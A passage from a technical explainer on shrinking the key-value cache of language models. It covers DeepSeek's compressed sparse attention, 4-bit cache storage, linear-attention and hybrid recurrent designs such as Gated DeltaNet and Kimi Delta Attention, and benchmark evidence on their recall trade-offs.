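In V3.2, the indexer accounts for 88% of the work at this length, because it scans every token in all 61 layers. V4-Pro's indexer scans a quarter as many keys, runs in only 30 of the 61 layers, and uses 4-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic. Together these changes cut its work sixteenfold. The main attention does more work than in V3.2, mostly because the HCA layers read all their entries.

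Ranking the scores is slow on current chips, so DeepSeek also stored them in 16 bits instead of 32. This doubled the ranking speed, and the selection still included 99.7% of the right entries.

### The size of the cache at a million tokens

The developers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving open-weight models, compared the caches of V3.2 and V4-Pro with every number stored in 16 bits. For each token and layer, V3.2 stores a latent vector of 576 numbers (1,152 bytes) and an indexer key of 128 numbers (256 bytes), for a total of 1,408 bytes. Over 1,048,576 tokens and 61 layers, the cache takes up 83.9 GiB.

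V4-Pro has 30 CSA layers and 31 HCA layers. A CSA entry takes up 1,024 bytes and its indexer key another 256, so each CSA layer stores 1,280 bytes for every four tokens, or 320 MiB for the whole context. Each HCA layer stores 1,024 bytes for every 128 tokens, or 8 MiB. The total is 30 × 320 MiB + 31 × 8 MiB = 9.62 GiB. V3.2's cache is 8.7 times as large. The sliding windows add less than 8 MiB.

Almost all of the remaining stored context is in the CSA layers. *Physically Partitioned KVCache Format for CPU–GPU Load Balancing in MoE Inference* (2026) reports that for V4-Flash with 32 sessions of 64K tokens each, the 21 CSA layers hold 14.1 GB and the 20 HCA layers only 0.34 GB. Merging more tokens in the HCA layers would therefore save very little.

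In practice, hosts store most of these numbers in 8 or 4 bits, which roughly halves V4's cache again. At a million tokens and the precisions DeepSeek uses, V4-Pro's cache is 10% the size of V3.2's, and V4-Flash's is 7%. DeepSeek estimates that V4's cache is about one-fiftieth the size it would be with a common form of grouped-query attention that uses eight key-value heads and 16-bit storage.

### Sharing entries across layers

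DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash on September 10, 2026, retiring V4-Flash at the same time and beginning to phase out the larger V4-Pro (DeepSeek, 2026). The new model has 552 billion parameters in its main network. Its attention design, Compressed Sparse Attention 2 (CSA2), replaces both CSA and HCA.

IndexCache and IndexShare, described in the previous section, let several layers use one selection of tokens, but every layer still stores its own cache. CSA2 shares the stored entries too. The report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) defines three modes, and each layer has one of them permanently:

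- **Full:** the layer stores its own entries and indexer keys, and runs the indexer to select from them.
- **Reindex:** the layer uses entries and indexer keys from an earlier layer, but scores them with its own indexer query and makes a new selection.
- **Reuse:** the layer uses both the entries and the latest selection from earlier layers.

In every mode, each layer computes its own attention query and keeps its own 128-token window, so two layers that read the same 512 entries can still weight them differently.

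The model has 40 layers, and the first two use only a window. The next 18 merge tokens in pairs and form three groups of six, each with one Full layer followed by five Reuse layers. The last 20 do not merge tokens. They consist of one Full layer, four Reindex layers and 15 Reuse layers, all of which read the entries stored by the Full layer.

As a result, only four of the 40 layers add to the long-range cache. Three of them store half an entry per token and the fourth stores a whole one, so V4.1-Flash stores 2.5 entries per token in total. Its predecessor, V4-Flash, stores about 5.4, even though it merges tokens much more.

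Eight layers run an indexer, and DeepSeek narrowed the search for four of them, the Reindex layers. The Full layer among the last 20 layers scores every position in the context and chooses 512 entries for itself. It also divides the context into blocks of eight positions and keeps the 2,048 blocks with the highest-scoring positions. The Reindex layers then search only those 16,384 positions. With a million tokens of context, the indexers score about 2.7 million keys for each generated token, compared with 5.5 million in V4-Flash and 64 million in V3.2.

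DeepSeek calculates that generating one token takes only 25% more computation when the context grows from 4K tokens to a million. The increase comes from the four layers that have to scan the whole context.

### Running half the model on the prompt

Prefill normally sends every prompt token through all the layers, because each layer derives its keys and values from its own input. V4.1-Flash avoids half of this work with a design that DeepSeek calls a causal encoder-decoder, in which the first 20 layers are the encoder and the last 20 are the decoder. The decoder's long-range entries come from the encoder's final output, so most prompt tokens can stop after layer 20. Generated tokens go through all 40 layers. The model therefore uses about 8 billion parameters for each input token and 16 billion for each output token.

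The idea comes from YOCO ("you only cache once"), a 2024 design in which the upper half of the layers reads a cache produced by the lower half. The split reduces arithmetic but not memory use. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) points out that in the general form of the design, every decoder layer still stores its own keys and values, so the cache is as large as in an ordinary model. V4.1-Flash saves memory through CSA2.

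Each decoder layer computes its sliding-window entries from its own input, so the decoder has to process some prompt tokens before the model can start to write. The top layer's window depends on the previous 128 tokens in the layer below, which depend on another 128 tokens in the layer below that, and so on. An exact result would require running the decoder on the last 20 × 128 = 2,560 prompt tokens.

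For agents, this would take more computation than the design saves. The median step that Zhu and colleagues recorded in coding sessions had 875 tokens of fresh input. Sending those tokens through 40 ordinary layers takes 35,000 layer passes, where one pass is one token going through one layer. With the encoder-decoder and an exact decoder window, it takes at least 875 × 20 + 2,560 × 20 = 68,700 passes.

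DeepSeek instead runs the decoder on only the last 128 prompt tokens and accepts an approximate result. The total falls to 875 × 20 + 128 × 20 = 20,060 passes, or 57% of the ordinary number. This share approaches 50% as prompts get longer. DeepSeek simulated this shortcut during the later stages of training to help the model adapt.

### Recomputing the recent window instead of storing it

DeepSeek uses the same shortcut, which it calls SWA (sliding-window attention) Bounded Replay, for sessions that pause and resume. It keeps the long-range caches of paused sessions on solid-state drives for at least 72 hours. To resume from a given point, the model also needs the window entries at that point, which are unmerged and differ from layer to layer.

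With V4, DeepSeek saved the windows at the end of each prompt and each answer. One saved window for V4-Flash contains 43 × 128 = 5,504 entries and takes up about as much space as the long-range cache for 1,000 tokens of text. Agents work in many short steps, so the saved windows made up nearly half of all cache data on the drives. Most were useless within minutes, once the session had moved on.

The V4 report suggested storing no windows and recomputing them when needed. Recomputing them exactly for V4-Flash means processing the last 5,504 tokens again, and DeepSeek found that this took too much computation in production.

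For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek keeps the encoder's windows for a few minutes in a pool that takes up 10% of each server's ordinary memory. If a user returns after that, the server reprocesses only the last 128 tokens of the stored text. Those tokens can still attend to the long-range cache, but their local attention can't include anything before the first of them, so the rebuilt windows are slightly wrong. The error depends on where the stored text ends, so the same prompt can produce slightly different internal states depending on what was in the cache.

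Dropping the windows nearly halves the storage used on the drives. Since the long-range cache is also about a quarter the size of V4-Flash's, the total is about an eighth of V4-Flash's. Other hosts can choose whether to accept the approximation. SGLang, another serving program, supports both uses of replay but leaves them off by default, according to its developers at LMSYS (2026).

### Four-bit storage

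V4 stores most of the numbers in each main cache entry in 8 bits each, and the 64 that carry position information in 16 bits each. V4.1-Flash stores every number in the entry in 4 bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so each group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor that stretches or shrinks those values to fit the group.

The model normalizes the entries before storage, which prevents outliers large enough to ruin the precision of their whole group. Normalization keeps every number below about 22.6 in magnitude, and the largest that DeepSeek saw in training was around 10. Late in training, DeepSeek rounded the entries so that the model could adjust to the rounded values. The sliding windows stay at 8 bits because they proved more sensitive to rounding.

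The server converts the 4-bit numbers back to a higher precision before computing attention. The format therefore saves memory and data transfer but not arithmetic, and it works on chips that can't multiply 4-bit numbers directly.

Each entry and its indexer key take up 356 bytes: 256 for the entry's 512 numbers, 32 for their scale factors, 64 for the key, and 4 for the key's scale factors. The model stores 2.5 entries per token, so the long-range cache takes up 890 bytes per token. DeepSeek's first model needed 437 times as much, or about 389,000 bytes per token, so its cache for a million tokens would fill 380 GiB.

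### How many sessions fit in memory

A server with 200 GiB of HBM left after loading the weights could hold about 2 sessions of a million tokens each with V3.2, 20 with V4-Pro and 230 with V4.1-Flash. But the first two figures come from vLLM's 16-bit calculations and the third from DeepSeek's 4-bit format. The table shows each model at 16 bits and at the precision actually used.

For V3.2 in actual use, it adds 128 bytes for an 8-bit indexer key to the 656 bytes per token and layer that vLLM (2025) gives for the main cache. For V4-Pro, it uses vLLM's estimate that lower precision halves the cache. For V4-Flash, it uses DeepSeek's statement that the cache is about four times the size of V4.1-Flash's.

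| Model | Cache at 1M tokens, 16-bit (GiB) | Sessions in 200 GiB | Cache at 1M tokens, as used (GiB) | Sessions in 200 GiB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V3.2 | 83.9 | 2 | 47 | 4 |
| V4-Pro | 9.6 | 20 | 4.8 | About 40 |
| V4-Flash | 6.7 | 29 | 3.5 | About 57 |
| V4.1-Flash | 3.1 | 64 | 0.87 | 230 |

At equal precision, V4.1-Flash fits 27 times as many sessions as V3.2, rather than 115 times as many. In actual use, its cache is about a quarter the size of V4-Flash's. Sharing entries across layers accounts for a factor of 2.1, and the lower precision accounts for most of the remaining reduction.

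These are upper limits on capacity. They leave out the windows and working memory, and a host may run out of computing power or bandwidth before it runs out of space.

### Evidence on quality

The savings follow from the design, so anyone can check them, but there is much less evidence on how much merging reduces quality. The main text of *DeepSeek-V4* does not compare the same model with and without merging. V4-Flash's base model (the version before fine-tuning) scored 44.7 on LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long documents, while V3.2's scored 40.2 with almost three times as many active parameters. A model with merged entries can therefore beat an older one without them, but V4-Flash also had different training data and other changes to its architecture, so the gain doesn't show that merging is harmless.

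Scores at a million tokens are similarly hard to interpret. On MRCR, which tests whether a model can find particular items in a long conversation, V4-Pro scored 83.5, compared with 76.3 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its accuracy was stable up to 128K tokens and then declined. Many models get worse as the input gets longer, and these scores don't show how much of the decline was due to merging.

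DeepSeek tested several parts of V4.1-Flash separately, but *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives the results only in words. The encoder-decoder performed about as well as the baseline, 4-bit storage caused "marginal" degradation, and replaying only 128 tokens had a "negligible" effect. Without the scores, outsiders can't tell how large a loss DeepSeek considers marginal, or on which tasks it occurred.

The published comparison of base models gives some reason for caution about long contexts, because V4.1-Flash scored 45.2 on the long-context test LongBench-V2, against 51.5 for the much larger V4-Pro. The two models were roughly equal on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning (74.1 for V4.1-Flash against 73.5), and V4.1-Flash did better on the coding test HumanEval (79.4 against 76.8). The smaller cache may be partly responsible for the lower LongBench-V2 score, but V4-Pro also has three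 times as many active parameters, and V4.1-Flash trailed it by a similar or larger margin on some short-prompt tests, such as recalling obscure facts.

After fine-tuning, V4.1-Flash did well on agent tasks, which involve long contexts. It solved 74.2% of DeepSWE, a software engineering test, compared with 62.7% for V4-Pro and 54.4% for V4-Flash. DeepSeek credits nearly all the gains from fine-tuning to better training tasks and environments. So the compressed cache at least did not prevent a large improvement.

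The Chinese company Kuaishou ran a controlled test of a related method, which condenses stretches of text into summary entries. Its *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) compares two ways to compress distant text 1,024-fold. Compressing it in a single step gave an average score of 70.6 on the retrieval test RULER, and compressing it in stages scored 2.05 points higher. How a model merges tokens therefore matters as well as how many it merges. Kuaishou's test models, unlike DeepSeek's, also kept some layers with full attention, which may have recovered details that the summaries lost.

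DeepSeek calls V4's architecture relatively complex. To reduce risk, the company kept many components that had worked in early tests, and V4.1-Flash simplifies some of them. DeepSeek's own tests of V4.1-Flash showed no systematic loss of ability, but it warns that the limits of the new methods are not yet well understood. An indexer may select the wrong entries, and up to five further layers now reuse its selection. The approximate windows may also cause errors just after a session resumes. DeepSeek plans more stress tests of both methods.

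## Hybrid models: a fixed-size memory in most layers

The designs described so far shrink the cache, but it still grows with every token of context. A recurrent layer instead updates a fixed-size memory with each new token, so it does the same amount of work to generate a token after a million tokens of context as after a thousand. Because this memory loses detail, developers usually build hybrid models, in which most layers are recurrent and the rest keep a KV cache.

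### Linear attention

Linear attention leaves out the softmax, the step in which full attention turns scores into weights, so the output is just the sum of (q · k) v over all the tokens so far. The query is the same in every term, so the layer can combine the keys and values first and apply the query afterwards. It keeps the running total in a matrix S, which it updates once per token:

S ← S + k vᵀ

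output = Sᵀ q

Here k vᵀ is a grid of every number in the key multiplied by every number in the value. The key determines where in the matrix the layer writes, the value is what it writes, and the query determines where it reads. In Moonshot's Kimi K3, each head's matrix has 128 rows and 128 columns, according to SGLang's *Kimi K3*. It holds 16,384 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens stored separately.

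Writes interfere with each other because they share the same matrix. If the matrix holds two associations whose keys have length one and meet at an angle θ, reading with the first key returns the first value plus cos θ times the second value. The interference disappears only when the keys are perpendicular. At most 128 keys of 128 numbers can all be perpendicular to each other, and a long text has far more tokens than that.

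### Correcting and forgetting

Plain linear attention also can't replace an outdated fact. SGLang gives the example of a text in which a man lives in Beijing and later moves to Shanghai. Both cities stay in the matrix, and a query about where he lives may return a blend of the two.

The delta rule addresses this by reading before it writes. The layer looks up the value r that the matrix already returns for the current key, then adds only the difference between the new value and r:

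r = Sᵀ k

S ← S + β k (v − r)ᵀ

The model computes β, a number between 0 and 1, for each token. If the key has length one, reading the memory with it right after the update returns (1 − β) r + β v. The old value r disappears when β is 1 and stays unchanged when β is 0.

This correction affects content stored under similar keys but leaves other stale content in place. Gated DeltaNet, which Alibaba uses in its recent Qwen models, therefore shrinks the whole matrix slightly before each correction. It multiplies S by a decay factor α between 0 and 1, which the model also computes for each token. The complete update is

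S ← α (I − β k kᵀ) S + β k vᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), Moonshot's version, replaces the single α with a separate decay factor for each row of the matrix, so a K3 head has 128 of them. It can then keep some features of the past while quickly forgetting others. If all the factors are equal, KDA becomes Gated DeltaNet. As *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out, KDA still uses a single β for the strength of the correction.

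To see how the rules differ, suppose each key is two numbers and each value is one, so the memory is a pair of numbers. An earlier token with key (0.6, 0.8) and value 1 left the memory at (0.6, 0.8). Now a token arrives with the same key and the value 4.

| Rule | Settings | Memory after decay | Memory after writing | Value read back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear attention | None | (0.6, 0.8) | (3.0, 4.0) | 5 |
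| Delta rule | β = 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | (2.4, 3.2) | 4 |
| Delta rule | β = 0.5 | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.5, 2.0) | 2.5 |
| Gated DeltaNet | α = 0.9, β = 0.5 | (0.54, 0.72) | (1.47, 1.96) | 2.45 |
| KDA | α = (1, 0.5), β = 0.5 | (0.6, 0.4) | (1.596, 1.728) | 2.34 |

In the Gated DeltaNet row, the decay lowers the stored value from 1 to 0.9. The new value is 3.1 higher, and the layer writes half of that difference, 1.55, along the key. Reading back gives 0.9 + 1.55 = 2.45.

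An older write has passed through more decay steps than a recent one, so the memory also carries information about order. Moonshot relies on this and gives K3 no other encoding of position. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team reports that leaving position encoding out of its hybrid's attention layers made almost no difference during pretraining. After fine-tuning, however, that version was much more likely to keep generating text without stopping, so the team kept the encoding.

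Updating the matrix one token at a time would leave a chip's arithmetic units mostly idle during prefill. Serving programs therefore process the prompt in chunks, using large matrix multiplications that give the same result. The chunked method requires dividing by accumulated decay factors, which can become extremely small. In K3, Moonshot keeps each step's decay factor at or above about 0.7%, so that the numbers stay within a range the chip's fast matrix units can handle.

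### State-space layers

State-space layers, which come from control theory, use nearly the same mechanism. They carry a hidden state h from token to token, update it as h ← A h + B x, where x is the current input, and read it as C h. In early versions, A, B and C were the same for every token, so what the layer kept couldn't depend on the content. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, computes B, C and a step size from each input. The step size affects how much of the old state is kept. In Mamba-2, each head's state is a matrix S, updated as S ← a S + b uᵀ, where b acts as the key and u as the value. This is linear attention with a decay factor but without the delta rule's correction. Tan and colleagues report that Nvidia combines Mamba layers with some full-attention layers in its Nemotron models.

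### How many layers keep a cache

A few full-attention layers give the model direct access to individual tokens, which a fixed-size memory can't reproduce exactly. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compared different ratios of linear layers, which use a fixed-size memory, to full-attention layers. General language modeling performance changed little across the ratios, but recall of specific items improved with more full-attention layers. The paper recommends three to six linear layers for each full-attention layer. The models it tested had at most 1.3 billion parameters and a context of 4,096 tokens, so the results don't show whether the same ratios suit much larger models.

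Most developers have nonetheless chosen ratios in or near that range. *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) reports that Moonshot found the best balance of quality and efficiency with three KDA layers to one attention layer. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) lists a ratio of three to one for Qwen3.5-397B and seven to one for another large open model, Ring-2.5-1T.

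The number of full-attention layers a model needs also depends on what its other layers do. Gao and colleagues trained 80-billion-parameter models in which only 5 of 49 layers used full attention. When the other 44 had only a sliding window of 128 tokens, the model scored 54.9 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 61.8 for a model with full attention in every layer. When those 44 layers could also read selected tokens from the cache of the nearest earlier full-attention layer, the score was 62.2. The second version needed no more cache than the first, and only about a tenth as much as the model with full attention in every layer.

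### The cache saving

If three of every four layers are recurrent, the KV cache shrinks to a quarter of its former size, and the recurrent layers add a constant amount of memory per session. In the notation of the first section, the memory traffic for each generated token becomes

W/B + cL/4 + 2s

where s is the size of the recurrent memory, which the chip reads and then writes back at every step.

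Kimi K3 has 93 layers, of which 69 use KDA and 24 use MLA. Each MLA layer stores 1,152 bytes per token. According to SGLang, the KDA layers' recurrent memory takes about 54 MB per session on each GPU when the model is split across eight GPUs. This matches a calculation in which each of the 69 layers has 96 heads, each head stores a 128 × 128 matrix at 4 bytes per number, and the total is divided by eight. The table compares K3 with a hypothetical version that uses MLA in every layer.

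| Context (tokens) | 93 MLA layers, GiB per GPU | K3, GiB per GPU | K3's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 75% |
| 8,192 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 32% |
| 131,072 | 13.1 | 3.4 | 26% |
| 1,048,576 | 104.6 | 27.1 | 26% |

Below about 700 tokens, the recurrent memory takes up more space than it saves. At a million tokens its size is negligible, but the 24 MLA layers still store 27 GiB. DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 9.6 GiB for the same context at the same 16-bit precision, so compressing the cache in every layer can save more memory than removing it from three-quarters of them. The comparison is rough because the two models also differ in number of layers.

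A smaller cache is also easier to move. Some hosts run prefill on one group of machines and decode on another, and must send each session's cache across a network. *Prefill-as-a-Service* argues that hybrids reduce this traffic enough for ordinary Ethernet to carry it, which would let the two groups of machines be in different data centers.

### The Kimi Linear experiments

*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Moonshot, reports the best-known controlled test of a recurrent hybrid. It compares full MLA with hybrids under the same training recipe. The main model has 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and uses three KDA layers for each MLA layer.

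After 1.4 trillion training tokens, the KDA hybrid scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro and 84.3 on the long-context test RULER, while the full-attention model (MLA) scored 47.2 and 81.3. A third model, with Gated DeltaNet in place of KDA, scored 47.9 and 80.5, about level with full attention. KDA's finer control over forgetting therefore seems to have mattered more here than the switch to recurrent layers.

The KDA hybrid reduced the KV cache by up to 75%, as expected from its ratio of layers. *Kimi Linear* reports that the hybrid takes 1.84 milliseconds per output token at a million tokens, about six times faster than the 11.48 milliseconds for full MLA. Reading a cache one-fourth the size would explain only a fourfold speedup. The rest probably came from larger batches, which the smaller cache left room for. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) describes the difference in speed between linear and full attention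 as marginal at around 4,000 tokens.

Zhang and colleagues present Kimi Linear as the first linear-attention hybrid to beat full attention in fair comparisons, including in reinforcement learning. Because the models had matched training, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished products. But Moonshot was testing its own design, and the model had only 3 billion active parameters.

### Larger models

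Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, scales the design up to 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka calls K3 essentially a production version of Kimi Linear. At this size, full attention in every layer would take more than 100 GiB of memory per GPU for a single million-token session, which gave Moonshot a strong practical reason to avoid it.

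In its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company estimates that K3 converts training compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, Kimi K2. This estimate covers all the changes together, including a new mixture-of-experts design, better data and connections that let later layers use the outputs of much earlier ones, so it doesn't measure KDA's contribution separately. In its launch announcement, Kimi (2026) credits KDA, combined with the reuse of cached prompts, for a competitive token price.

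Alibaba has used three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer since Qwen3-Next in September 2025. To test the choice, the Qwen team trained three models on 480 billion tokens, each with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. One used full attention in every layer. The other two used full attention in every fourth layer and either Gated DeltaNet or a 128-token sliding window in the rest.

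The Gated DeltaNet hybrid averaged 53.8 across nine benchmarks, compared with 51.2 for the sliding-window hybrid and 49.9 for full attention. It beat full attention on all the benchmarks except the coding test EvalPlus, where it scored 49.7 against 51.0. Its largest gain, from 39.7 to 47.5, was on another coding test, MultiPL-E, which covers several programming languages. The Qwen team cautions that the results don't show which component caused each improvement. Most of these benchmarks use short prompts, so they are weak evidence of how well the recurrent memory works over a long session.

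Alibaba's Qwen experiments and Moonshot's both show that hybrids can match or beat full attention of the same size. Gated DeltaNet clearly beat full attention in Alibaba's test but only matched it in Moonshot's. The two tests used different amounts of training and different baselines: Moonshot compared against MLA, and Alibaba against an attention design based on its own Qwen3.5.

### Combining recurrent and sparse layers

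At long context, the few remaining attention layers account for most of the cost of running a hybrid. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) timed a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and found that its full-attention layers took up most of the time in each decode step. Full-attention layers also limit how many sessions a server can hold.

Two models from August 2026 apply sparse attention to those layers. GLM-5.3-Flash, from Z.ai, has 320 billion parameters (18 billion active). It combines 34 KDA layers with 11 DSA layers, whose indexers work on compressed keys. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters in its main network (6 billion active), plus 51 billion in lookup tables that the server can keep in ordinary memory. It has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each layer of Qwen Sparse Attention (QSA).

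Recurrent layers remove most of the stored cache, and sparse attention reduces how much of the remaining cache each step reads. The table gives figures for a hypothetical 45-layer model at 1,048,576 tokens. Its attention layers have the same dimensions as DeepSeek-V3.2's, and its recurrent layers have the same dimensions as Kimi K3's. The traffic figures include writing the recurrent memory back. GLM-5.3-Flash divides its layers in the same way, but its own figures would differ.

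| Layers | Memory traffic per generated token (GB) | Stored per session (GB) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 45 full attention | 54.4 | 54.4 |
| 45 DSA | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| 34 recurrent, 11 full attention | 13.7 | 13.5 |
| 34 recurrent, 11 DSA | 1.9 | 15.0 |

The combination cuts traffic about 28-fold and storage 3.6-fold. Neither method alone cuts traffic nearly as much, and nearly all the reduction in storage comes from the recurrent layers. The recurrent memory makes up a larger share of the combined design's traffic at shorter contexts, and would account for about two-thirds of it at 131,072 tokens.

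QSA reduces the indexer's computation by averaging the keys of every four neighboring tokens, which leaves a quarter as many entries to score. The indexer selects up to 512 of these four-token blocks, or 2,048 tokens, the same number as DSA. It has four query heads, compared with 64 in DeepSeek-V3.2.

The Qwen team chose QSA over IndexShare, in which several attention layers reuse one selection. In a hybrid, three recurrent layers separate each attention layer from the next, and the attention layers need less similar selections. In a 35-billion-parameter test model, sharing one indexer between two attention layers lowered the RULER score below that of full attention. QSA matched full attention and cut the indexer's running time by an estimated three-quarters.

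To add QSA to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the team trained the indexer on about 2 billion tokens and then the whole model on roughly 200 billion. The resulting model averaged 76.8 on eight short-prompt benchmarks, compared with 75.9 for the same model with full attention in those layers. On MRCR, which tests finding items in a long conversation, the QSA version scored about one point lower at 128K and 256K tokens but higher at 512K (40.5 against 30.7) and at a million (26.4 against 20.7). Both versions scored above 90 at 256K tokens, the length of the training sequences in that stage, and dropped sharply at longer lengths, so sparse attention was not the main cause of the low scores at a million tokens.

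At a million tokens, QSA made the attention layers 7.6 times as fast as full attention in prefill and 4.9 times as fast in decode. These figures exclude the recurrent and feedforward layers, so the whole model speeds up less. The Qwen team also reports that the base model beat the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on 8 of 14 benchmarks, with about a ninth of the training compute. But Qwen3.5 already used Gated DeltaNet, so this improvement must come from the other changes.

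### How widely developers have adopted hybrids

Tan and colleagues' inventory of 59 releases, which runs to September 22, 2026, shows how quickly hybrids have spread. Developers disclosed enough about attention to classify 58 of them. The researchers call a model "hybrid" if it combines two or more ways of handling context, including a mix of sliding windows and full attention. The last column counts only the hybrids listed with linear-attention or Mamba layers.

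| Period | Classifiable releases | All hybrids | Hybrids with recurrent layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022–2023 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024–2025 | 25 | 9 (36%) | 6 (24%) |
| 2026, to September 22 | 27 | 17 (63%) | 9 (33%) |

Most of the increase since 2024–2025 comes from hybrids without recurrent layers, such as DeepSeek-V4 and Google's Gemma 4. Of the nine recurrent hybrids in 2026, six are Qwen models. MiniMax, by contrast, abandoned its early recurrent hybrids for full attention and later moved to sparse attention.

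The researchers chose which releases to include and did not weight them by use, so the percentages don't describe the whole market. They separately looked at eleven high-scoring open-weight models in a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index taken on the same date.

| Model | Release (2026) | Total parameters (active) | Attention design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | September | 1.02T (42B) | 60 sliding-window and 10 full-attention layers |
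| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September | 552B (8B prefill, 16B decode) | CSA2 with sliding windows |
| K2-Horizon | September | 375B (23B) | Full attention |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | August | 320B (18B) | 34 KDA and 11 DSA layers |
| GLM-5.3 | August | 744B (40B) | DSA with shared selections |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August | 176B including tables (6B) | 3 Gated DeltaNet to 1 QSA |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (August version) | August | 1.6T (49B) | CSA and HCA |
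| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | August | 2.4T (95B) | 3 Gated DeltaNet to 1 full attention |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August | 27B (all) | 3 Gated DeltaNet to 1 full attention |
| Kimi K3 | July | 2.8T (104B) | 3 KDA to 1 MLA |
| MiniMax-M3 | June | 428B (23B) | 3 full-attention and 57 MSA layers |

Five of the eleven models have recurrent layers, but all eleven can still look up stored entries from the context, whether those entries represent single tokens or merged groups. K2-Horizon made the list with full attention in every layer, so a model doesn't need a newer design to score well. Scores on the index also depend on model size, training data, fine-tuning and how long a model reasons before answering. As Tan and colleagues stress, the list therefore can't show that any attention design makes a model better.

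## Where the savings shrink: lost recall, short prompts and serving software

The efficiency figures so far mostly depend on long contexts, well-tuned software and little loss of accuracy. If any of these is missing, the savings are smaller or come with lower quality.

### How a model can miss something it has read

A sparse-attention layer misses a fact when the indexer ranks it too low. With a budget of 2,048 tokens, the layer doesn't read the token ranked 2,049th, however relevant it is. Merging causes a different error, because the layer may read the right entry after a digit or name in it has been blended with neighboring tokens. In a recurrent layer, later tokens partly overwrite earlier ones, and Tan and colleagues point out that the layer can't look up individual past tokens at all. Only the indexer's mistake is reversible, since a later step may still select the skipped token.

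Questions that depend on several linked facts are riskier. Suppose page 10 of a long file names the engineer who approved a bridge, and page 150 names the firm that employs her. To say which firm was responsible, the model has to find her name first and then search for it, because page 150 doesn't mention the bridge. A model that finds each fact 95% of the time would complete a chain of four lookups only about 81% of the time.

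*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that adding linear-attention layers to a model gives it little extra ability to do multi-step lookup, which the paper treats as a composition of functions in which each step's output sets up the next. The proof covers Mamba and Gated DeltaNet, among others. For block-sparse attention, the paper uses 2-Sum, the problem of finding pairs of numbers that add up to a target. One full-attention layer can solve it with a single head of dimension 3. A layer that selects blocks of B tokens needs heads × dimension × numerical precision to grow at least in proportion to B log n, where n is the length of the text. The composition result applies to a single pass through the model. A model that writes out its reasoning can do one lookup per pass, so the limit may matter less in practice.

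Training experiments also suggest that recurrent layers have trouble with recall. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) finds that linear layers use learned knowledge and very short contexts well, but models need attention to recall anything more than a few hundred tokens back. Because linear layers learn such recall far more slowly, the paper predicts that even with much longer training they could replace only sliding windows of a few thousand tokens. It proposes an experiment on hybrids that could test this prediction directly.

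### MiniMax's path from linear to full to sparse attention

MiniMax has tried three approaches in turn. MiniMax-Text-01 interleaved full attention with Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention. In October 2025 the company released M2, which has 230 billion parameters and uses full attention in every layer. Many users asked why it had gone back to full attention, and MiniMax (2025) published an answer on October 30.

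Sun, M2's pretraining lead, writes in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the hybrid matched full attention on the tests everyone used at the time (MMLU, BBH, MATH and LongBench). At larger scale, however, it had clear deficits in complex multi-hop reasoning. The team built new metrics to measure this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but couldn't be sure that the metrics would still predict real performance in a bigger model, or that the hybrid had no other hidden weaknesses. Sun gives no scores for the deficit, so outsiders can't judge its size.

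Sun also described the serving software for linear attention as immature. The recurrent memory was much more sensitive to low-precision storage than a KV cache, and the team still had to work out prefix caching and speculative decoding. He thought all three problems could be solved.

Sun's overall view was that the efficient designs needed more work before they could clearly outperform full attention. Some readers concluded that efficient attention had failed, but tscholak (2025), whose own team was building hybrids, objected in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that MiniMax hadn't said that.

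MiniMax also tried to convert M2 into a hybrid of full and sliding-window attention, and published the results in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). The team continued pretraining for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens and varied the ratio of layers, the position encoding and how it mixed the two kinds of attention.

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
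| RULER, common words, 32K tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, common words, 128K tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| RULER, several queries, 128K tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| MTOB, translation into English | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| τ²-Bench, retail (customer service) | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom (customer service) | 32.5 | 21.0 |

The common-words task asks for the most frequent words in a long list, which requires reading the whole list. MTOB asks the model to translate a rare language using reference material in the prompt. The hybrid's scores fell sharply on both tasks but did not fall on RULER at 32K tokens. Sun attributes this to the heads that retrieve distant text, which form early in pretraining and can hardly be changed by later training. If so, a model trained as a hybrid from the start might do better. The results also don't carry over directly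 to learned sparse attention, which can select distant tokens that a sliding window never reaches.

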